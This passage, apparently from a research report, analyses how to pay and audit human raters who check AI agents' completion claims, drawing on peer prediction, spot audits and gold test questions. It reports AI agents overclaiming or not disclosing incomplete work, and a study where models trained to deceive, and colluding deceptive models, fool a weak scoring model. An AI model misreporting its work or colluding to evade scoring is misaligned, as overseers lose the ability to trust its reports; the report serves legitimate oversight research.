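The game made this kind of coordination unusually easy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, points out that players could learn to coordinate over many rounds. Raters usually don't see colleagues' verdicts or keep the same partners. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that the researchers told players only how the payments worked, whereas a real employer would encourage honesty. The comparison with flat pay is also imperfect, because the players on flat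 pay were alone and had nobody to copy.

But the biggest difference from rating is that answering honestly took the players no effort. They could see their candy, while a rater has to read a transcript to learn what to report. Flat pay would therefore probably do much worse with raters than it did in the game. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit work in which honest answers take more effort, but they didn't test it. Raters would have to work harder to answer honestly, but they could still coordinate on an easily spotted signal with no effort.

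The experiment didn't test the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule either. Like the fourth rule, that rule pays poorly for unanimous answers. The fourth rule stopped groups from becoming unanimous but didn't make any of them honest. Its payment table was hard to reason about, though, and a clearer rule might have worked better.

### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to AI models' answers instead of people's verdicts. Several models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one of the answers (the target) is. The expert then reads a second model's answer (the source) and estimates again. The source's score is

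log Pr(target | source) − log Pr(target)

If the expert judges the target's answer ten times as likely after reading the source's answer, the source scores 2.3. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps predict what others will say, so the expert doesn't need to know which answer is right.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, to questions drawn from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, to favour the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as the model being trained, this second round restored most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on direct verdicts from a judge model, even one with 7 billion parameters.

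The method detected deception best when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies heavily on the source, and a misleading source harms its predictions more. They found the same pattern with the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained to win human approval.

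The scores could become misleading with a stronger expert. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly reached 0.24, so an employer with a capable judge model may do better to use it that way. The results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge.

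Collusion remained a problem too. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one model was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers mostly scored higher even when most of the models were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues' mathematical guarantee covers a model that deceives alone, but not models that collude.

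Some of the difficulties with paid raters disappear when models are scored instead of people. A model doesn't lose half an hour by reading carefully, so the scores don't have to make up for that time. The developer can also keep models from seeing one another's answers, score them on thousands of questions, and test several experts on questions with known answers before choosing one. In most of the experiments, the deceptive models were following instructions or had been trained on false answers. A rater who approves a false claim usually isn't hiding a right answer they know, so the main result doesn't carry over to raters who haven't checked the work.

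However, models may be more prone to shared mistakes. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar data, can make the same error without coordinating. Training on the scores could also favour anything that makes answers predictable, including a common style or a popular misconception. Human raters would have to notice such a pattern and trust one another to use it, but training can reinforce it without either step.

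The models' answers were also much longer than a rater's verdict, typically 300 to 1,000 words including the reasoning. Two people can agree on "approve" for many reasons, but they are unlikely to pick the same passage from a long transcript by chance. An employer could ask raters to cite the lines that support or contradict a claim and pay them when their citations match. Raters who judged by tone would find it harder to match, unless they all learned to cite the last test result.

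## Spot audits in peer grading

Raters who all judge reports by tone can earn well by agreeing with one another, but not if someone outside the group re-reads enough of the reports. University teachers already use this kind of check in peer grading, where students mark one another's essays and a teaching assistant re-marks some of them. A student can skim an essay and give it a high mark, much as a rater can skim a report and approve it.

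*Mechanical TA* (Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown, 2015) describes three years of peer grading in a computer science course at the University of British Columbia. About 70 students wrote short essays almost every week, and in the later years three classmates reviewed each essay. At first, students were supervised, and an assistant marked every review they wrote. Those who reviewed well became independent, and then got full marks for each review unless an assistant checked it.

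The assistants checked a random sample of essays, plus every essay with a mark of 80% or higher, so that students couldn't avoid the work by giving everyone a high mark. An assistant who found a poor review could also mark the same student's earlier reviews. In the first year the team promoted students too readily, and many of them later went back to supervision because of checks and appeals. The audits could evidently find careless graders, but the course had no group without audits, so it can't show how many students graded more carefully because of them.

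### Fixed pay unless an auditor disagrees

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019) analyse a simple version of this scheme in *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth*. Graders receive a fixed reward if they aren't audited, and lose some of it if an audit finds that their grade differs from the trusted one. With enough audits, careful grading is each person's best choice whatever the others do.

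Gao and colleagues prove that, for every suitable peer-prediction rule they knew of, a teacher who uses peer prediction on the unaudited essays needs at least as many audits as one who uses fixed pay. Under fixed pay, audits only have to outweigh the effort of reading, while under peer prediction they also have to outweigh what graders can earn by agreeing on something they noticed at a glance.

Suppose reading a report costs a rater $2 worth of effort, and an audited rater can expect $8 more after reading it than after judging it by tone. Under fixed pay, the employer has to audit 25% of reports (2/8). Now suppose the employer uses the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule on the other reports, at $5 a point. In the earlier example, raters who all went by tone scored 0.48 and raters who all checked scored 0.15, so tone pays $1.65 more per unaudited report. If *q* is the share of reports audited, checking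 pays everyone better than tone only when

8*q* − 2 ≥ 1.65(1 − *q*)

which requires auditing about 38% of reports.

Peer prediction does help by a weaker standard. If raters expect their colleagues to check, auditing 17% is enough to keep each of them checking, because the peer score also rewards it. But at that rate the whole group could still switch to tone, which would pay them all more. Gao and colleagues wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on raters trusting one another.

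Their proof assumes that graders care only about their average reward and make either the full effort or none. It also assumes that the trusted grade may be wrong but isn't biased, and that the chance of an audit doesn't depend on the grade a student gives. Finally, it assumes that payment amounts are fixed and only audits cost the teacher anything, which suits course marks better than wages.

The crucial assumption is that, without audits, all graders would earn more by agreeing on the low-effort signal than by grading honestly, even if reading took no effort. In the 2016 version, Gao and colleagues mostly treated the signal as identical for all graders and unrelated to quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), the team's summary of the later article, allows the signal some relation to quality, as long as graders agree on it more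 than they agree after careful reading.

### How many audits peer prediction can replace

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. Their measure, also called spot check equivalence, is the share of items an employer would have to audit to motivate raters as well as a given peer-prediction rule does. A rule scores 0 if it motivates raters no better than random pay, and 1 if it motivates them as well as auditing every item.

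In a simulation, 50 raters each labelled 50 items, with four possible answers and error rates taken from a Mechanical Turk task. Pay depended on how many other raters each person outscored. When raters made a moderate effort, several scoring rules were slightly less effective than auditing half the items. Two others, including simple payment for agreement, were more effective than auditing 60%. All the rules did worse when effort was low, because they compared each rater with others whose answers were mostly noise.

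Xu and colleagues give three reasons for the difference from the earlier result:

- Gao and colleagues add up payments item by item, whereas ranking raters against one another usually gets more effort for the same money.
- They hold the payments fixed, although a larger penalty would reduce the number of audits needed. In the example above, doubling the $8 difference would halve the audit rate under fixed pay.
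- They assume that graders who make no effort all see the same signal. Their theorem applies only where lazy agreement would otherwise pay best, so it covers cases in which peer prediction is worth no audits to begin with.

The third point also limits the simulations. Xu and colleagues' simulated raters answered at random when they made no effort and always reported honestly, so they had no shared shortcut to exploit. Xu and colleagues accept that such shortcuts are common, and mention people who rate language models' answers by how authoritative they sound. Raters of completion claims face the same temptation, so the values of 50 to 60% probably don't apply to them. Raters' earnings also limit how large the penalties can be.

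Arranging raters in a hierarchy also lets a few audits cover more raters. Gao and colleagues describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues in which assistants audit only a top layer of students. Peer prediction then compares each lower layer with the one above, and honest grading becomes the only stable outcome. An employer could similarly audit a few lead raters and pay others for matching them. The others would still need to rate some of the same reports as someone above them, so the employer would pay to have many reports rated twice.

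### The audit rate that makes checking worthwhile

Take a rater who would otherwise approve everything. Reading a report costs them *c* in time and effort. It changes their pay only if the report contains a false claim (probability *p*), if reading would find it (*d*), and if an audit would have exposed the miss (*q*). In that case, reading saves them the penalty *L*. Reading is worthwhile when *q* × *p* × *d* × *L* is at least *c*, or

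*q* ≥ *c* / (*p* × *d* × *L*)

This applies Gao and colleagues' condition to a rater whose alternative to careful rating is approving everything. It assumes that the auditor is always right and that careful raters raise no false alarms.

The next table uses *c* = $2, *d* = 0.8 and *L* = $20. Three of its base rates come from Smyth and colleagues, who found that the share of explicit false claims differed greatly between agents on their benchmark.

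| Reports being rated | Share with a false claim | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 on OverclaimBench | 48% | 26% |
| All OverclaimBench runs | 35.9% | 35% |
| Example | 30% | 42% |
| Grok-4.6 on OverclaimBench | 8% | None is enough (1.56) |
| Example | 2% | None is enough (6.25) |

At these prices, even auditing every report isn't enough when the base rate is below 12.5%. At 2%, the employer would have to audit each report more than six times. The required audit rate also depends on what counts as a false claim. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed a complete review that it hadn't done, but in another 54% of runs it didn't disclose that its review was incomplete. If raters also had to flag those reports, the base rate would be 62% and auditing one report in five would be enough.

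A reading cost of $2 suits a short report. If reading takes $10 worth of time, the penalty has to rise to $100 to keep the audit rate at 42%. The penalty can include the loss of future work. Mechanical TA raised the penalty by letting assistants re-mark a student's earlier reviews after they found a bad one.

Penalties also fall unevenly on people who work equally hard. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, argue that rewards should be fair in each case, not just on average, since an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F isn't the same as a B. At a 30% base rate, a careful rater who judges 50 reports a week would lose an average of about $25 a week to audits, but would lose nothing in 28% of weeks and $60 or more in 13%. Peer prediction isn't an obvious fix, because most of the rules Burrell and Schoenebeck tested on simulated and real peer grades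 tracked grading quality poorly.

Some field evidence suggests that announced audits can work when false reports are common. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally hired private firms to measure their pollution, and 29% of those firms' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For half the plants, the researchers assigned the firms at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. They also announced that an independent team would re-measure 20% of readings, and in the second year they tied pay to accuracy.

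False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The changes came as a package, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the audits. The changes also removed the firms' need to please the plants they measured, a kind of conflict of interest that raters of AI agents don't usually have.

### What gold items change

Gold items avoid the problem of rare false claims, as the planted errors in Yin, Su and Li's scheme do. Let *g* be the share of all items that are gold false claims. Even if ordinary reports contain almost no false claims, reading is worthwhile when

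*g* ≥ *c* / (*d* × *L*)

With the same figures, the employer needs false gold in 2 / (0.8 × 20) of items, or 12.5%. This holds only if raters can't tell which items are gold. If they recognise half of them, the required share rises to about 22%.

A rater could still pass by flagging everything unread. Occasional audits of flags prevent this at little cost. A careful rater spends $2 on each item and loses another 50 cents on average by missing a fifth of the false gold. If the employer audited one in seven flags on ordinary reports, a rater who flags everything would also lose about $2.50 per item, so flagging everything would no longer pay better than reading. Careful raters seldom flag ordinary reports when false claims are rare, so the employer would have few such audits to do.

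Employers can show the same gold item to many raters, but each item takes work to prepare. For Mechanical TA, Wright and colleagues chose 27 essays from an earlier year and had the same four assistants mark each one. The assistants then met to settle their differences, and the team discarded every essay the assistants couldn't agree on. The meetings also trained the assistants and exposed ambiguities in the marking guide.

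Gold essays, whose marks are already known, can also help decide where to audit. *Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes a later system that can mix these essays into students' ordinary grading and then direct teaching assistants to the students who grade them badly.

### Auditing approvals more often than flags

A teacher can also save work by letting the chance of an audit depend on the grade. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2020) works out the best way to do this when only two grades are possible. In one example, 80% of essays are good, graders and assistants are each right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading. With three graders per essay, assistants have to mark 50% of essays if the audit rate is fixed, but only 18% if it depends on the grade. With ten graders per essay, the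 18% rises to 23%.

Under the best scheme, other students' grades don't help in choosing whom to audit, because the guarantee has to hold even if all the others are lazy. The scheme also requires teachers to ignore some of the trusted marks they already have. If an assistant marked an essay because the grade one student gave it triggered an audit, using that mark to check every other grader would weaken the link between the grade each student gives and their chance of being audited.

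An employer can't copy the audit rates directly. Zarkoob and colleagues' students earn nothing unless an assistant checks their grade and agrees, so an audit is a chance to earn. The best scheme therefore audits the rarer grade more often, which stops students from always giving the common one. An employer who pays raters unless an audit goes against them should swap the two rates. With the same figures, that means auditing 29% of approvals and 10% of flags, or about a quarter of all reports, which is still half as many as a single rate would require.

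In the example with a 30% base rate, suppose that careful raters also flag 10% of true claims. A single audit rate then has to be 59%, because careful raters sometimes lose money over these false alarms. With separate rates for approvals and flags, the employer can audit 48% of approvals and 20% of flags, or 39% of all reports. Separate rates also let audits work at base rates as low as about 14%, instead of 22%, but not at 2%.

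The lower rate for flags gives raters a new reason to flag. When the penalties are equal, a rater who has read a report and is still unsure does best by flagging it whenever the chance that it is false exceeds

*q*(flags) / [*q*(flags) + *q*(approvals)]

At a single audit rate, the cutoff is 50%. With audit rates of 20% and 48%, it falls to 30%, so raters will flag many reports that they think are probably true. A penalty of about $47 for a wrong flag would bring the cutoff back to 50%. But careful raters with the same hit and false-alarm rates would then do worse than those who approve everything, so the employer would have to audit more approvals.

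Peer graders have found a similar way around targeted checks. Appeals discourage very low marks and extra audits discourage very high ones, but Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown point out that students can still give every essay a mark close to the average. Their system estimates how often each student does this without considering the essay, and lowers the student's grading score. A rater who can only approve or flag has no such middle option, but would have one if the employer added a verdict such as "partly supported".

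### When the auditor is wrong

A persuasive report can fool an auditor too. If a careful rater flags a false claim and the auditor misses it, the rater loses money despite being right, while a rater who approved the report without reading it would lose nothing.

Let *a* be the chance that the auditor catches a false claim that a careful rater would find. Reading then saves the rater *L* with probability *a* and costs them *L* with probability 1 − *a*. The required audit rate becomes

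*q* ≥ *c* / [*p* × *d* × *L* × (2*a* − 1)]

If raters always overturn penalties for correct flags on appeal, the last factor is just *a*. The table applies both versions to the example with a 30% base rate, again assuming raters raise no false alarms.

| False claims the auditor catches | Audit rate without appeals | Audit rate with successful appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 42% |
| 90% | 52% | 46% |
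| 80% | 69% | 52% |
| 70% | None is enough | 60% |

An auditor who misses three in ten of these claims can therefore make the whole scheme fail, unless raters can show they were right. Asking raters to cite the contradicting passage when they flag a report would prevent many of these mistakes before anyone had to appeal. The auditor should still reach a first verdict without seeing the rater's. Assistants using Mechanical TA 2 do roughly this, marking the essay themselves and then judging the students' reviews with a separate guide.

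Most appeals in peer grading come from the students who wrote the essays. Wright and colleagues required a 100-word explanation to discourage frivolous appeals. Because an essay's mark was the median of three reviews, an appeal was worthwhile only if two of the reviews seemed unfair. In the later system, appeals fell from about one per student in 2018 to 0.57 in 2021 and 2022. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown attribute much of the fall to a new button for reporting an individual bad review.

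Students have reason to contest a low mark but little reason to contest a generous one. Agents have no interest in appealing the ratings of their reports, so the employer would hear only from raters who had lost money. A false claim that both the rater and the auditor approved would stay hidden until someone relied on the work.

### Auditing long transcripts

Audits take a lot of staff time even when the work is short. The essays in the original course were about 300 words long. In the four courses that used Mechanical TA 2, each with 118 to 194 students, teams of three to five assistants audited between 474 and 934 essays per course. If everyone handed in all 11 assignments, each course produced roughly 1,300 to 2,100 essays, so the assistants re-marked at least a fifth of them.

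Auditing 42% of 1,000 agent reports, at 25 minutes each, would take about 174 hours. The automated file check that Smyth and colleagues use could reduce this time by comparing every report's claims about files with the transcript, leaving auditors to check claims about whether the work succeeded.

The employer could also use a detector to choose which approvals to audit. The guided detector that Yang and colleagues tested caught 87% of unfaithful claims and flagged about 2% of faithful ones. Suppose it did equally well on the claims that raters miss, and the employer audited every approved claim it flagged. At a 30% base rate and with careful raters, the employer would do about 66 audits per 1,000 reports, or 28 hours of work. A rater who approved a false claim would face an 87% chance of an audit, about twice what the formula requires. At a 2% base rate, even an 87% chance isn't enough,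 so the employer would still need gold items.

The detector would probably do worse than this in practice, because the claims that fool raters may also fool the detector. Random audits are still needed to measure how often that happens. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a way to combine AI judges with human audits of 5 to 15% of items. Its statistical guarantees depend on choosing the audited items partly at random, not on the accuracy of the judges. The guarantees held in tests where all the judges failed on the same 8% of items. An employer could use such a method to estimate how many false claims get past its raters. If it audited only the reports the detector flagged, it would never see the false claims that both the rater and the detector had missed.

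## CrowdFlower's test questions and the workers who learned to recognise them

When false claims are rare, employers have to rely on gold items, which work only while raters can't tell them from ordinary reports. CrowdFlower, which passed small labelling jobs to workers on Mechanical Turk and other sites, built its quality checks around gold items and called them test questions. The company later became Figure Eight and is now part of Appen, which sells training data to AI developers and still runs much the same system.

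### An entry quiz, then one question per page

Before starting a job, workers take a quiz of only test questions, according to Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*. Those who fail aren't paid for the quiz and can't work on that job again. Those who pass then see pages of ordinary items, typically with one test question on each. If their accuracy on the test questions falls below the employer's minimum at any point, they lose access to the job and Appen disregards all their answers, according to its *Guide To: Test Question Settings*. The test questions are visible gold, because workers who miss one normally see the right answer and the reason for it.

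A minimum score is an unreliable filter when there are few questions. On a ten-question quiz with a pass mark of 70%, a worker who is right 80% of the time will fail 12% of the time, while one who is right only 60% of the time will pass 38% of the time. If quiz answers count towards the running score, a worker who passes with seven out of ten is removed after one more mistake.

Ipeirotis (2011) objected to cut-offs of this kind because good workers only have to stay just above them, while decent workers whose answers would still be useful lose the job. He proposed paying the full rate to workers who meet the standard and less to the others, depending on how many of them it would take to meet the standard together. For example, three raters who are each right 80% of the time reach about 90% by majority vote, so each might earn a third of what a 90% rater earns. But the vote is this accurate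 only if they make different mistakes, and a persuasive false claim may fool all three.

The quiz is also harder to use with long items. Ten agent reports at 25 minutes each would take over four hours, and raters who failed would go unpaid for that time. An employer would probably have to pay raters to take the quiz or shorten it, and a shorter quiz would misjudge more of them.

### What workers can learn from a small set

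Raters who see the same gold reports repeatedly can learn to recognise them. Within one job, Appen shows each test question to a worker only once, and the worker has to stop when the questions run out. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 per job. But employers reuse questions across jobs, and Appen's *Guide to: Test Question Creation Interface* warns that long-term workers may eventually learn the answers to the ones they get wrong.

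A rater who judges 16 agent reports a day, one in five of them gold, will see every item in a 50-item gold set in about three weeks. After that, the rater's score on repeated items partly measures memory. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) also shows that small, reused gold sets are vulnerable to workers who pool information.

Workers can learn which answer is usually right without remembering any particular item. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) measured how much this affects later labels. The four researchers, three of whom worked at CrowdFlower, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether products matched a shopper's search. About 83% of the results were "not matching", such as a phone case offered to someone who had searched for a phone.

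The team randomly assigned workers to five versions of the job that differed only in their training questions. Every worker had to complete 20 training questions to enter the job and then saw five more for every 20 results, with an explanation after each mistake. The last column of the table gives the share of all the other results that a majority vote among five workers wrongly labelled "not matching". It follows from the precision and recall that Le and colleagues report for these votes.

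| "Not matching" among training questions | Average accuracy of workers | "Not matching" results they labelled correctly | Other results the majority called "not matching" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 35% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 32% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 30% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 30% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 42% |

Workers labelled more of the "not matching" results correctly when "not matching" was the right answer more often in training. Their overall accuracy rose too, because that answer was usually right in the real work. But even the most accurate group scored below the roughly 83% that someone would have got by answering "not matching" every time.

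Majority votes were most accurate (87.7%) when nearly half of the training questions were "not matching". When the training mix resembled the real work, accuracy fell to 85%, and the votes missed far more of the unusual results. In checks of completion claims, the unusual results are the false claims, so raters trained on a gold set with as few false claims as the real work would learn to miss them.

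Le and colleagues tried each mix only once, with 17 to 37 workers who got through the training, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. The share of "off topic" questions also changed from group to group. These limitations are less likely to explain the steady rise in the third column.

### A gold set made mostly of false claims

An employer who fills the gold set with overclaims, hoping to catch more of them, may pass raters who don't read the reports. If 80% of the gold reports are false, a rater who flags everything unread scores 80% and clears a 70% minimum. Honest raters would also learn to expect false claims. The table shows the effect on 100 ordinary reports, 10 of which are false, if the careful rater from earlier sections sets the threshold that would give the most right answers on the gold set. It uses the same bell-curve assumptions as before.

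| False claims in the gold set | False claims caught, of 10 | True claims flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 16.5 |
| 80% | 9.5 | 40 |

Raising the false share from half to four-fifths catches about one more false claim but adds more than 20 false alarms. If these verdicts were used in training, agents would lose approval for a large share of their accurate reports.

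Appen likewise advises employers to use equal numbers of yes and no answers. But good test questions should also resemble ordinary work, and a balanced set doesn't. If 2% of ordinary reports are false, and one report in five is a test question, with half of the test questions false, then about 86% of the false claims a rater finds will be planted. That does little harm if the rater has to read the transcript to find them, but a lot if the report's wording gives them away.

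### Generating gold by program

Making a varied gold set by hand is slow. In 2011 Oleson and colleagues, several of them from CrowdFlower, described a way to generate one with a program. The employer starts from items with known answers and uses the program to add errors that workers are known to overlook. Workers who miss an error then get feedback about it. *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues, 2015) cites the method as a source of test items and training feedback.

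Generated gold suits completion claims when a report contains facts that a program can check. If raters often fail to notice that files went unread, a program could make test questions by inflating the file counts in many honest reports and removing the admissions of unfinished work. A person would still have to check that each altered report made sense. Generated gold would work least well for the false claims that are hardest to write a rule for, such as a wrong explanation of why a repair works.

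### How workers got past the checks

To see how people behaved when an employer did little to stop cheating, Gadiraju and colleagues paid 1,000 CrowdFlower workers 20 cents each to fill in a survey about their recent tasks, with most of the platform's quality controls switched off. Two simple attention checks served as gold questions, and 432 workers failed at least one.

Only 335 of the 568 people who passed the checks answered everything properly. Five experts sorted the other 233, along with the 432 who had failed, into types, and placed some people in two.

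| Type | Typical behaviour | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Fast deceivers | Typed gibberish or pasted the same text into every box | Nearly 60% of those who failed a check |
| Rule breakers | Gave fewer keywords than the question required | About 65% of those who passed but answered poorly |
| Smart deceivers | Gave irrelevant answers in the right format | About 13% of all 665, and over 20% of those who passed but answered poorly |
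| "Gold standard preys" | Gave good answers but failed a check | Over 6% of all 665 |
| Ineligible workers | Ignored the entry requirements | About 2.5% of all 665 |

The smart deceivers' behaviour is the closest to what this report calls gaming. Nearly 50 of them passed the checks, making up about 8% of everyone who passed. They spent longer on the survey than the fast deceivers, so an employer who looked only for suspiciously quick work would miss some of them. About 40 good workers failed a check. On a platform that discards all the answers of anyone who fails, the employer would have lost their work too.

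Many workers also began well and then got worse, often by their second or fourth written answer. Those who passed the checks tended to slip at the fourth, where a second set of questions about past tasks began. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so fatigue or harder questions could explain the decline. An entry quiz alone would not have caught it.

These frequencies are a poor guide to professional raters. The survey was short and badly paid, and its checks were obvious to anyone paying attention. Gadiraju and colleagues also inferred motives from answers, so some of the "deceivers" may have misunderstood the questions. Answers got worse as questions took more effort. That pattern seems the most likely to apply to professional raters, since reading a transcript takes far more effort than typing five keywords.

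### Raters who ask an AI

Since 2015, AI has given workers a much easier way to produce plausible answers. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies have lost work for using AI to do it. One contractor told Cox that this happened "all the time" among thousands of colleagues. Two of the contractors worked through Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI training and said it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have used AI. In July 2026, Benja's *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* summarised a New Scientist investigation that found the same practice among many people paid to train leading models.

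Interviews can't show how common this is, but surveys give a rough idea for other kinds of crowd work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used language models for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey of researchers, 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds had noticed AI use. Experienced researchers noticed it more often, which suggests that others had overlooked it. Nine of the 155 researchers whose responses the team analysed said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

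The researchers who noticed AI use mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast work, but a verdict of "approve" or "flag" has no writing style. Asking raters to explain their flags would give a reviewer something to read, but Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones. According to Cox, OpenAI's project documents include an instruction to reviewers not to use detection software, because it is unreliable.

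Gold items don't solve the problem, because an AI may pass them. Yang and colleagues tested a guided detector, and if results for single claims also held for whole reports, a rater who copied its verdicts would score over 90% on a balanced gold set. A rater who copied the same model with a simple prompt would score about 78%, enough to clear a 70% minimum.

Even if the verdicts were that good, the employer would be paying a person for a check it could run itself at a fraction of the price, and it would no longer have a second opinion. False claims that got past the employer's own detector would tend to get past the rater's chatbot too, while high gold scores made human review appear to be working.

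One defence is to run candidate gold reports through widely used models and keep plenty that the models get wrong, as OpenAI's contractors did when they tested their planted bugs against an AI critic. This makes gold more expensive, because someone has to establish the right answer without those models, and newer models will eventually get the same items right. The gold set may also become too hard to show whether an honest rater has made an effort.

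A ban on AI may not be the best policy for this work. In the *DiscoveryAgent* test, people who could question an AI with access to the full record found far more planted errors than those who couldn't. An employer could give every rater an approved AI tool and measure what the rater adds with gold items that the tool gets wrong. Unlike a ban, this would distinguish raters who use AI to help check the work from those who approve it without reading it.

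Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Ordinary test questions should catch this kind of rater quickly.

### When the gold is wrong

Test questions with wrong official answers can also lower the scores of workers who answer correctly. Appen's *How to: Monitoring Test Questions* shows one whose official answer was that a tweet was neutral, though every worker had correctly called it negative. Another asked how many likes a tweet had, and the number had changed since someone wrote the answer. Appen lets workers contest such questions, and pauses a job if too many people miss and contest them. The employer can then correct the answer and restore the workers' scores.

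A few wrong answers in the gold set can make an accurate rater much more likely to fail. Suppose a rater gives the right verdict 90% of the time and must get at least 16 of 20 gold reports right. If all the official answers are correct, the rater has about a 4% chance of failing. If one in ten is wrong, the rater's expected score drops to 82% and the chance of failing rises to about 28%. Under Appen's rules, the employer would also throw away all of a failing rater's previous work on the job.

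Appen's remedy needs care when the items are completion claims. If every worker disagrees with the official answer about a tweet, the answer is probably wrong, but every rater may approve a report marked as false because it is very persuasive. Such a report is among the most valuable items in the set. The employer should check the transcript to decide whether the report was marked correctly, because going by the raters' votes would remove the false claims they most need to learn to catch.

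Raters may also fail valid gold questions for reasons outside their control. In a survey of 160 US data workers for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had no adequate training. Among those with a target time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. AWU-CWA is a union and TechEquity an advocacy group, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond. There appears to be no public count of how many raters have lost work over faulty gold questions. But if a rater fails because they had ten minutes to read a half-hour transcript, replacing them would not fix the problem.

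### The price of keeping gold fresh

An employer can make gold harder to recognise by using each item less often. The time this takes depends mostly on how many raters see each item. Suppose 20 raters each judge 16 reports a day, one in five of the reports is gold, and each gold report takes an hour to prepare and check.

| How many raters see each item | New items per day | Staff hours per day |
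|---|---|---|
| All 20, once each | About 3 | About 3 |
| 5, once each | About 13 | About 13 |
| Only 1 | 64 | 64 |

Testing 20 raters would take eight full-time people if each item were used only once in total. Showing each item once to every rater takes a twentieth of the work, and no rater sees the same item twice. Raters could still compare notes, so it makes sense to give them the items in different orders and retire each item soon after its first use.

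Gold reports can also come from ordinary work that has been audited. An auditor has already checked whether their claims are true, and nobody has edited them, so they contain no signs of tampering. When 37% of reports are false, auditors who spend 25 minutes on each report find a false one about every 68 minutes. When only 1.8% are false, finding one takes far longer than writing one. Auditors' mistakes also end up in the gold set, so a second person should check each audited report before anyone's pay depends on it.

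The employer could reasonably use audited reports for most of the true claims and the common kinds of false claim, and edited reports for the rare, severe kinds. Each source should supply both true and false claims. If every true claim came from an audit and every false one from an editor, raters might learn to tell them apart by style.

### Feedback that teaches and secrecy that protects

Once raters learn from feedback that a gold report was a test and what the right answer was, it can't test them again, and it may not be a fair test of their colleagues either. But feedback also makes gold useful for training, and in the study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, only visible gold clearly improved on the baseline.

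Appen compromises by hiding the answers to some test questions, particularly those that an employer plans to reuse. Workers never learn that these were tests. But the hidden questions don't count towards a worker's accuracy or lead to removal, and the employer has to score them by hand. The hidden questions can therefore measure quality, but they give workers no extra reason to be careful.

The same conflict affects the search for AI use. Cox quotes an instruction to reviewers not to tell contractors why they are under suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide. A wrongly accused contractor then has nothing specific to answer. Faulty test questions would be just as hard to correct if raters never saw which ones they had failed, because Appen's workers can contest a question only when they know about it.

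Bonuses also reveal information. Yin, Su and Li's scheme pays raters extra for each planted error they catch, so an itemised payment would identify every planted report the rater caught. A monthly total reveals less, but it gives raters little idea of what they did right and makes the reward feel more distant from the work.

Delaying feedback can ease the conflict. The employer could circulate a batch of gold reports for a week, retire it, and then show all the raters the right answers with the relevant transcript passages. For the 20 raters above, each batch would need 16 new reports, or about 16 hours of preparation a week. Raters could contest any answers they thought were wrong before the scores affected their pay. But a rater might repeat the same mistake in up to 80 reports before seeing the answers, so new raters probably need immediate feedback on separate practice items.

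An employer can also use hidden items to test whether raters are improving at the work or only learning the test items. The employer would prepare new gold reports, randomly choose which to reuse with feedback and which to keep secret, and compare raters' scores on the two groups over several weeks. Raters are probably getting better at checking claims if their scores rise on both groups, but if scores rise only on the reused reports, they have learned those reports.

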